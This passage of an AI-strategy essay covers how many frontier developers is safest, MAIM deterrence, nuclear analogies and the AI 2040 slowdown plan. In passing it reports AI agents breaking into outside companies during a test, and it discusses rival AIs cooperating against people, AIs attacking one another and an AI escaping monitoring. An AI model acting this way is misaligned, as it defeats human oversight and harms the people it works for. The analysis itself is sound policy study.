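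A lone developer would face less of this pressure, but people could still lose influence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US dominates the world and AIs do almost all the work. The government depends on taxing AI companies, much as an oil-rich state depends on oil revenue, and no longer needs taxes from its citizens. Competition would probably speed up this loss of influence and make it harder for any one company to stop.

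### More developers who could cause a catastrophe alone

Each additional developer could also have a disastrous accident, lose its model to thieves or give dangerous people access. In *AI 2027*, outside evaluators find that a small public version of OpenBrain's AI could help amateurs design a biological weapon. This model is very hard to misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but the government thinks that terrorists who obtained a copy of it would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

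If each developer with such a model has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk is about 3 per cent a year with three developers, 10 per cent with ten and 18 per cent with twenty. Another developer's trustworthy AI may not help if the harm spreads faster than anyone can respond.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one, but they admit that more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to detect and disable it in time. They therefore doubt that adding projects would make people safer overall.

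### Whether several powers would remain several

In the basic model of *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a single AI prevails if attack time is less than lag plus defence time. Takeoff, the period of development before an AI can plan an attack or a defence, cancels out because it lasts equally long for every AI.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, because the length and shape of the takeoff make no difference. But faster AI should also prepare attacks and defences faster, while the follower may still be just as many months behind. If both preparation times shrink by a factor *m*, a single AI prevails when

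(attack time − defence time) / *m* < lag.

Suppose an attack takes 12 months to prepare, a defence takes 6, and the other AIs are 3 months behind the first. At normal speed, several AIs survive because the 6-month difference in preparation time is longer than the lag. If AI makes preparation five times faster, the difference shrinks to 1.2 months and the first AI wins. The same 3-month lead therefore becomes decisive once AI more than doubles the speed of preparation.

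An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, the AI compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rivals alone. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks only when its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. If it values a failed attack at 55 instead, it attacks when that chance is above about 11 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect AIs to attack unless failure would leave them much worse off, and suggest making the consequences of failure more severe.

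More rivals also make attacks less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating all of them is 73 per cent with three rivals and 59 per cent with five, just below the 60 per cent threshold. Dividing its resources among more targets would lower its chances further. However, if all the rivals had the same weakness, a single attack might defeat five as easily as one.

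Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself. In this model, secrecy helps several powers survive, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint harder to sustain. The models differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the AIs can't make reliable agreements. They think each AI would have reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway.

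Consensus-1 is designed to solve that problem. If such a system is possible, rival AIs could avoid war and still end up as one AI that serves several interests. Whether any of those interests were human would then matter more to people than the number of AIs.

The models also cover only attacks by AIs, so they leave out government actions that reduce the number of developers. In the slowdown ending, a government order removes five American developers, and in the version with closer rivals the US also merges its leading projects. Fewer developers are therefore likely to remain than the models suggest, and the losses may come during a crisis, when having several developers would be most useful as a safeguard.

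### Which dangers grow with the number of developers

The table gives a rough judgment for developers that stay close together in capability.

| Danger | From one developer to three | From three to ten |
|---|---|---|
| One company or small group seizes power | Falls a lot | Falls slightly |
| No developer has a trustworthy AI | Falls, unless all share the same flaw | Falls slightly, or more if trustworthy AI is rare |
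| Rival AIs cooperate against people | Becomes possible, especially with two | Probably falls |
| Competition pushes people out of decisions | Rises a lot | Rises slightly |
| One developer causes a catastrophe alone | Rises | Keeps rising |

Most of the benefit of having more developers comes from the second and third, while each new developer adds to the risk that one acting alone causes a catastrophe. That favours having a few developers rather than one or many, at least if developers usually succeed in building trustworthy AI. If attack turns out to be much easier than defence, even three may be too many. If hardly any developer succeeds in building trustworthy AI, there is a stronger case for a fourth or fifth, but also for building none of these systems yet.

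All this assumes that the developers stay close in capability. Ten companies three months behind an accelerating leader give little protection against it, so limiting the acceleration probably does more to prevent a seizure of power than adding another company.

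## Deterrence between rival AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage any project about to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage alone could deter all of them from seeking one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

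MAIM would work much like a ceiling, but without a treaty. Each country could improve its AI until its rivals would rather attack than let it continue. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doesn't count MAIM as racing, because threats of this kind slow down both sides.

### What each side would watch for and attack

Under the proposal, governments would mainly watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human researchers. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, as in *AI 2027*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes a recursion from research in which AI only assists people. That distinction was already getting harder to make in 2026, as AI took over more of the leading companies' research.

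A government that detected a recursion in a rival's AI project would begin with covert interference. If the project continued, the government could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting small would show that the attacker was serious while giving the rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is believable because frontier AI is easy to damage. It depends on huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide underground, most labs have weak security, and a few suppliers make the essential hardware. Protecting all this would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind. The threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, since the developer loses its progress either way.

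In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, with the US as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
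| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence slows AI in the way the proposal describes. There is also a 17 per cent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the US does not back down. That wouldn't always mean war, but a policy with about a 40 per cent chance of failing once sabotage begins is a dangerous way to slow AI. The percentages are Delaney's own judgment, and multiplying them assumes that the premises are largely independent.

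### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by two of the proposal's three authors, describes that monopoly and the mutual deterrence that followed.

The US did offer to give up its monopoly. In June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The US would destroy its bombs once the controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also secretly building its own bomb, and the plan would have stopped that work while the Americans still had their weapons and knew how to make more. A trailing AI project today might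 object to a limit on AI for the same reason if the limit took effect before it caught up.

Some people in the West wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the US should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Others favoured attacking outright, because they expected a war to be far worse once the Soviets had the bomb. American leaders rejected this. They had at most a few dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference.

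The US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and it neither gave the US lasting dominance nor caused a preventive war. But the Soviet Union had no practical way to attack the American programme in the 1940s, whereas China could reach American AI projects with cyberattacks today. The nuclear monopoly is therefore better evidence of how a leader behaves than of how a frightened rival would.

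MAIM is more like attacks on nuclear programmes than like the nuclear standoff, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it to American action against Iran's programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons programme. The targets of such attacks have been countries without nuclear weapons, but sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project would mean attacking a nuclear power.

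### Waltz, Sagan and the limits of the comparison

In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more stable. He reasoned that even a few surviving bombs could destroy several cities, so no sensible government would expect to gain by attacking a nuclear state. Scott Sagan replied that Waltz expected too much of the organisations that look after the weapons, because officers may favour preventive war, safety procedures fail, and more nuclear states mean more opportunities for accidents.

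One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them taking off.

Waltz's argument doesn't require rivals to be equal, because a country with a hundred secure warheads can deter one with thousands. Nuclear history is therefore weak evidence that near-equality in AI would bring peace, since each side's ability to retaliate is probably what prevented war. If Chinese nuclear forces can survive anything American AI makes possible, China doesn't need equally good AI to protect itself. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World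 House and RAND, 2025) that even a country with superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear state's countermeasures.

Sagan's argument applies more easily to AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies during a test, and no government had ordered the break-ins. If one of those companies had been a Chinese AI developer, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for the start of a sabotage campaign.

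The table compares nuclear weapons with frontier AI in more detail.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A stolen design still needs uranium or plutonium | A stolen model runs on any suitable chips |
| What rivals can see | Tests and launches | Data centres, but not how capable the AI inside is |
| What triggers a response | An attack | Research that crosses an unclear line |
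| What the threat does | Destroys the attacker's country | Sets back a project before it succeeds |
| Advantage of being first | Lasted four years | May be permanent |
| Loss of control | A bomb does nothing by itself | An AI may act against its owner |

Easy copying could make AI the more stable of the two. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests that China could prevent American dominance by stealing the best American model. A commenter defending the proposal calls such theft a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But China would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

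The more serious difference is in what the threat does. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since its purpose is to prevent a monopoly for some years while states build something more stable. That is a fair answer to the complaint that MAIM isn't MAD, but it also means that the long nuclear peace provides little evidence that MAIM would work.

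### Whether sabotage would stop a project

David Abecassis makes the most detailed case against the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers can restore earlier versions of a model and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their scattered hardware. In the strategy games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

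A delay may not be enough to deter anyone if the prize is world dominance. Suppose a government values dominance at *V*, its project costs *C*, and sabotage works with probability *s*. If failure costs it only the project, racing is worthwhile when

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*.

With a prize worth 100 and a cost of 2, the government would race even if sabotage were 95 per cent likely to work. Sabotage would have to be at least 98 per cent reliable to deter it, though Abecassis acknowledges that less reliable sabotage might deter a cautious government. If sabotage is too unreliable to deter the government, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on other targets, and that greatly raises the risk of war.

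Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. The rival must spend money protecting its project, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They also expect threats to steer developers away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but they do not show that the rival would stop.

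A country with many AI developers is harder to sabotage. If sabotage has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each project, it has only a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five projects in a country that has five. Mazarr says neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A single national project would be easier to disable, but rivals would also have more reason to fear it.

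### Seeing the line and acting in time

Deterrence also requires each side to know when its rival has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal admits. Even a good intelligence service could raise mostly false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival has begun one. The service reports 90 per cent of real recursions but also raises an alarm 10 per cent of the time when there isn't one. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about five in six would be real.

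MIRI calls the proposal's method of securing inspections circular, because a state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but needs them to know when sabotage is justified. A rival could also advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. And if recursive self-improvement took only days or weeks, the other side might not react in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested that threshold. But a recursion could look like ordinary research for weeks, whereas a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious once it happens.

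Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip production or the concentration of compute, which are easier to monitor. A line there would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. A limit on compute would also have to be low, because frontier training runs are now fairly small.

The leading country could instead deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the US protects and conceals its projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If both countries adopted it, each would be racing with little knowledge of the other's progress.

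### Near-equality and the reason to strike early

If sabotage can start a war, a follower will consider it only when the danger of waiting is large enough. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage if left alone, *t* the chance that it would use this to end the follower's independence, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *w* the chance that sabotage starts a war. If the war would be as bad as losing independence, striking is worthwhile when

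*q* × *t* × *s* > *w*.

In these invented examples, *w* is always 10 per cent.

| Situation | *q* | *t* | *s* | *q* × *t* × *s* | Reason to strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is pulling away | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | Yes |
| Both expect to stay level | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | No |
| Rival is pulling away but has made believable promises | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% | No |
| Rival is pulling away behind strong defences | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% | No |

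Near-equality brings peace in this example only because both sides expect it to last. A country that is level with its rival today but expects the rival to start a recursion next month has the same reason to strike as a follower that is already losing. Delaney likewise says that the gap in capability is what counts, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a side that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may respond in extreme ways.

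Two proposed alternatives to MAIM are based on the last row. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other, and make their data centres and infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a leader with strong defences could safely seek a monopoly. Building the defences is also dangerous, because if a follower expects its chance of successful sabotage to fall soon from 50 to 20 per cent, it has a reason to act before the work is finished.

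Promises could reduce the danger, but they are hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince other countries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it. The promise would be convincing only if such a government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. The next president might also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

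But complete reassurance may not be necessary. Patell and Guest note that China might doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the US would get it, or that the US would use it to destroy China. If China were only slightly inclined to attack, a small increase in trust could be enough to dissuade it. The promise also needs to last only until China expects to catch up, so a follower that is close behind is easier to reassure.

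The leader can be tempted as well. If the US slowed down and China kept going, China would fear American dominance less, but the US might begin to fear being overtaken. TIME's article describes a hypothetical case in which Beijing leads and is about to start a recursion. A slowdown by the leader alone is therefore safer if it stops at parity than if it lets the follower pull ahead.

Parity between the US and China would also do little to reassure other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it couldn't disrupt or steal its rivals' AI. Countries behind the frontier could therefore start a conflict too.

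### What more time does

A slowdown gives governments more time to notice a dangerous project and respond. Suppose a recursion takes four months at full speed, and rivals need five months to detect it, agree that it is dangerous and act, so they respond a month too late. At half speed the recursion takes eight months, which leaves them three months to spare. This assumes that the developer obeys the limit, so an agreement on speed still needs enough monitoring to catch a developer that secretly goes at full speed.

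A slowdown also lengthens the period in which war could break out. If the chance of war were 2 per cent each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over five years and 18 per cent over ten. A slowdown that doubled the length of the dangerous period would have to halve the yearly risk to avoid making war more likely. Inspections, direct contact between governments and agreed limits might reduce the risk that much, but merely prolonging a tense standoff would not. Slowing down before either side is close to recursive self-improvement adds less risk, because rivals have little reason to attack yet.

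*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) weighs war against two other dangers of racing, losing to the rival and losing control of AI. It explains how a race could cause a war that neither side wanted. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both might expect to win. Cyberattacks might already have crippled one side without its knowledge. Faster warfare would leave leaders less time to think, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

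Rendall and colleagues nevertheless see reasons to doubt that either country would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and the target would have nuclear weapons. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about the odds, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and his colleagues near the low end.

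If leaders don't believe in superintelligence, a preventive war is less likely, but so is a serious effort to keep AI under control. Convincing them of the danger could therefore lead to either an agreement or an attack. The outcome depends heavily on whether they have begun talking and set up ways to check each other's claims by then.

The same paper also challenges the plan to build a long American lead and use part of it for safety work. That plan assumes China would let the US reach superintelligence first, or that the US could defeat China without unacceptable losses. The longer lead that Anthropic recommends could allow more time for safety work, but it could also give China a stronger reason to use force. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

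One recommended measure is sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments could share safety methods in the same way without first agreeing on how fast to develop AI or who should lead.

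## The AI 2040 plan for a slowdown that lets others catch up

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommended going much further than sharing safety methods. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China slow AI down together and that companies publish all their frontier research. Under the plan, dozens of companies in many countries would use the delay to reach the frontier. Adding frontier developers is one of the plan's aims, though most supporters of a slowdown consider it a drawback.

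The group wrote the plan as a story because it thinks many AI policies prove unworkable once someone describes them in detail. In the story, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, and monitoring is ready in 2030, the year in which AI Futures Project places the arrival of superintelligence if there is no deal. In the early 2030s the governments let AI improve again in small steps, and around 2035 they halt progress at the level of top human experts. Researchers use these AIs to solve alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

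Development under the plan is slow only compared with a race. In their introduction to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the economy in the story grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

### Slowing the leaders and speeding up the followers

Kokotajlo gives four principles. The first is to buy time by banning runaway automated research. Governments set a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The second is total transparency about research. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but keep customers' conversations and model weights private. The third is to let other companies and countries catch up, which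 Kokotajlo expects to follow from the first two. The fourth is to make the build-up of chips reversible, so that if the deal fails, everyone returns to roughly the compute they had before it.

| Step | Effect on the leaders | Effect on the followers |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Stops them, then sets their pace | None until they reach it |
| Publication of research | Removes their advantage in methods | Speeds them up |
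| Growth in compute up to 2040 | The US share falls from 80 to 35 per cent | China's share rises from 8 to 20 per cent, and other countries' from 12 to 45 |
| Agreed destruction of new compute | None while the deal lasts | None while the deal lasts |

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought critique by Tom Davidson, gives the compute shares. In absolute terms, American developers' compute grows more than 4,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, because the world total grows about 10,000-fold.

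A follower takes a little longer to reach a rising ceiling than a fixed one. In the earlier example, the follower reached a fixed ceiling in 6 months, but it would need 8 months if the ceiling rose by a quarter of a unit a month. Once the follower reaches the ceiling, nobody legally has better AI than anybody else.

Each of the two governments would regulate its own companies, but would need to be able to check on the other's. New chips are easier to track, since TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors would trace older chips through sellers' records and the electricity use of big data centres. Each country would then move its chips to sites that the other can audit. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

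### Why the authors want many developers

The main reason for letting others catch up is the fear of concentrated power that underlies both endings of *AI 2027*. If companies in many countries have similarly capable AI, no single company or president controls the only powerful system. Kokotajlo expects AI to become an ordinary commodity, with many equivalent products and public information about the values companies train into them.

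Many developers can also check one another. In the plan, AIs from other companies and countries watch each company's AIs, so an AI trying to escape would need help from AIs trained by rival companies or countries. Publishing methods probably weakens this check, because companies that use the same methods are more likely to build in the same hidden flaw.

According to the AI 2040 plan, companies would have little left to race for. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a detailed review, quotes the plan's reasoning that better algorithms are a company's main protection against competitors, and that sharing them with everyone removes this protection. In Gan's model, labs also stop racing if they publish everything at once. The reviewer is about 70 per cent confident that the plan would produce many roughly equal AIs.

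Critics in the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement replied that developers would still benefit from being first, and that the chance to publish attracts good researchers. One commenter said that Romeo Dean, who helped write the plan, had agreed in a podcast that most of the slowdown in research on algorithms would have to come from regulation. The ceiling therefore matters more than transparency for preventing a race.

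Cotra's doubts about keeping companies level apply only partly to the AI 2040 plan, because a common ceiling gives every company the same extra time for safety work. But keeping them level would still be hard, since the plan requires two rival governments to reorganize the whole industry.

### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had already used the letters A to D in 2025 to sort plans by how much political will they need. The S stands for shutdown.

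| Plan | What happens | Who slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China make a deal that lasts about ten years | Everyone, at a common ceiling |
| B | The US government takes the danger seriously but has no strong deal with China, so it relies on an American lead | Mainly American developers |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead of some months on safety | The leader |
| D | Companies race, and a few employees do what they can for safety | Nobody |
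| S | Governments ban AI research for an unspecified time | Everyone, wherever they are |

Plan A is the only plan that deliberately brings followers to the frontier. Plans B and C depend on somebody having a lead to use up, and AI 2040 predicts that the winner of a race will have very little lead. Plan S stops followers where they are, so today's order of developers stays the same while the ban lasts.

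AI 2040 prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because its authors expect any global ban to break down eventually. The world would then face the same race again, without having had expert-level AIs to help with alignment. Under Plan A, people also get rich during the slowdown, which gives voters a reason to support it. The authors are not certain about this choice, and Kokotajlo wrote in the forum discussion that Plan S might even be better. *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation* adds a political argument for Plan S, that recent public pressure points towards a shutdown far more than a managed slowdown.

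### What the untraced chips could do

AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, reports its calculation that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. A forum commenter asked why it should take ten years to finish work that would have taken about one.

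A secret project would be short of compute. In the branch of the story where China cheats, its secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. One of the plan's writers says in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of objections by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. This implies that a leading lab had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s.

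Davidson cites the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that rule to secret projects of different sizes, assuming a leading lab would have needed one more year.

| Hidden compute, in H100 equivalents | What it corresponds to | Time to do the leading lab's last year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 1.5 per cent of China's compute | 18 years |
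| 500,000 | The secret project in the story | 11 years |
| 1.6 million | The top estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 5 years |
| 3 million | 1.5 per cent of the world's compute | 3 years |

The result depends heavily on whether the missing 1.5 per cent of chips is spread around the world or mostly in one country. Suppose China has 8 per cent of the world's compute before the deal, or 16 million H100 equivalents. If all the missing chips were in China, inspectors would miss almost a fifth of China's chips even though they had found 98.5 per cent of the world's.

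The smuggling figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute at the time. The median is larger than the secret project in the story. It may be possible to find smuggled chips, since many are probably in large data centres, and one commenter thought most chips fail after about five years, which would remove the oldest by 2030. But smugglers have had more time since 2025, and sellers' records would list the wrong location for smuggled chips.

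Besides the obstacle of size, a secret project would have to stay hidden for years. In a reply to Zvi's readers, one of the plan's writers put the chance of a secret project reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent. Monitoring would also make it hard for the project to use the legally permitted expert-level AIs for its research.

### Whether public algorithms would undo the limit on chips

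Secret projects, terrorists and governments that never joined the deal can all read published research. Davidson points out that the published research includes dangerous methods. Companies publish a new algorithm before the international consortium that runs the deal decides whether anyone may use it, so a cheat could collect the banned methods for years and apply them all at once.

Better algorithms would also make the hidden chips more useful. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project would take just under two years to make up a thirtyfold shortage of compute and match what the leading labs could do on the eve of the deal. If regulation halved the pace of algorithmic research, the project would get there in nearly four years, still well before 2040. If the algorithms that work on a small cluster improved at only a tenth of the estimated rate,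 it would take 19 years.

The plan therefore depends on keeping algorithmic progress slow, and it aims for most improvement to come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. AI 2040 treats it as an advantage that companies will invest less in algorithms they can't keep to themselves. In the forum discussion, one supporter of the plan argued that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress works only with large amounts of compute. If so, the 19-year figure is closer to correct.

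A harsher critic in the same discussion thought researchers would probably discover and publish a different kind of algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that no limit on large data centres could contain it. The critic wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance. Another commenter replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support, but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

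One of the plan's writers told Zvi's readers that such sudden leaps have been rare, and that they would worry more if somebody showed that much more effort would go into finding one under Plan A. There is reason to expect more effort, because by the late 2030s the plan has millions or even billions of expert-level AIs at work, many of them on alignment. AI 2040 acknowledges that alignment research will produce some better algorithms as a side effect. Past leaps were rare when only people were looking for them, which is weak evidence about how rare they would be with that many AIs at work.

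Enforcement would be harder with many countries at the frontier. In one forum critic's scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and a lenient Indian regulator lets it pass. American officials, busy with dozens of other complaints, take months to respond, and by then other companies have copied the method. The critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way, and expected the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

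If each country's regulator independently had a 95 per cent chance of enforcing the ceiling properly in a given year, the chance that all of them would do so is about 90 per cent for two countries but only 60 per cent for ten. Replying to another critic, AI Futures Project wrote that transparency and the agreed threat to compute would significantly improve the present situation even if nations had to deal with the rest imperfectly, case by case.

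### If the deal breaks down

Under the fourth principle, the US builds nearly all its new data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted permission. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Unlike MAIM, it requires both sides to agree in advance to leave their new compute exposed.

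Davidson calls the growing compute overhang "dry tinder". The table shows how much the overhang would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal failed and nobody destroyed the chips, assuming the explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
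| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

A government that needed three days to confirm a violation and act on it would use up a fifth of the available time in 2033 and would be too late in 2040. More developers would also be able to start an explosion, since dozens of companies would have the chips and everyone would have the methods.

These durations are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* noted that some experiments take a fixed time, such as a week, which more chips can't shorten. But even an explosion ten times slower than in the table would take only about six days in 2040, leaving little time for diplomacy.

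The bigger problem is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Davidson observes that the fear of retaliation, which restrains both sides in a nuclear standoff, would work against Plan A. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of their physical economies. China would lose more in relative terms. By 2040 it would have 57 per cent as much compute as the US, but only a tenth as much if both sides had only the older chips they keep in reserve.

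As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of a country's compute before anybody could stop the bombing.

The plan's safeguard is supposed to protect a world with many powers, but it works best with two. If Europe reached the frontier, it might place some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The US could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could even break the deal together.

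Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips and improve algorithms slowly. Countries could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. One drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning they can't. A freeze would also leave the US with about 80 per cent of the world's compute, so fewer new countries would reach the frontier.

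*Plan A by AI 2040* disputes that a faster intelligence explosion is necessarily much more dangerous. It argues that after several more years of research, people would know more about alignment when the explosion began, and that neither they nor their AIs would have to go at full speed.

Whether the risk of the deal collapsing is acceptable depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. Suppose the deal has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it holds. If a race carries a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe, the plan is safer even if a collapse would certainly end in catastrophe, because the overall risk would be 52.5 per cent. If a race carries a 10 per cent risk, the plan is safer only if a collapse carries a risk below 15 per cent. Davidson reasons in much the same way and remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

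### The conditions for a slow and crowded frontier

On paper, slow progress and many developers are compatible. A common ceiling prevents the leaders from pulling away, and shared methods and chips bring the others up to it. For this to work in practice, several things have to be true at once:

- Both governments prefer a tie to a race. Alexander thinks China would, because it is losing. But Zvi reports the objection that China would accept equality and nothing less, while the US would insist on staying ahead.
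- Inspectors find nearly all the chips in each country, since a good worldwide average could hide a large secret stock in one of them.
- Frontier AI continues to need a great deal of compute, even after years of published research.
- The ceiling binds every company, including those with the most lenient regulators.
- Governments can detect a violation and destroy the violator's compute within days, and are willing to pay for it with their own.
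- The deal lasts until researchers have solved alignment, however long that takes.

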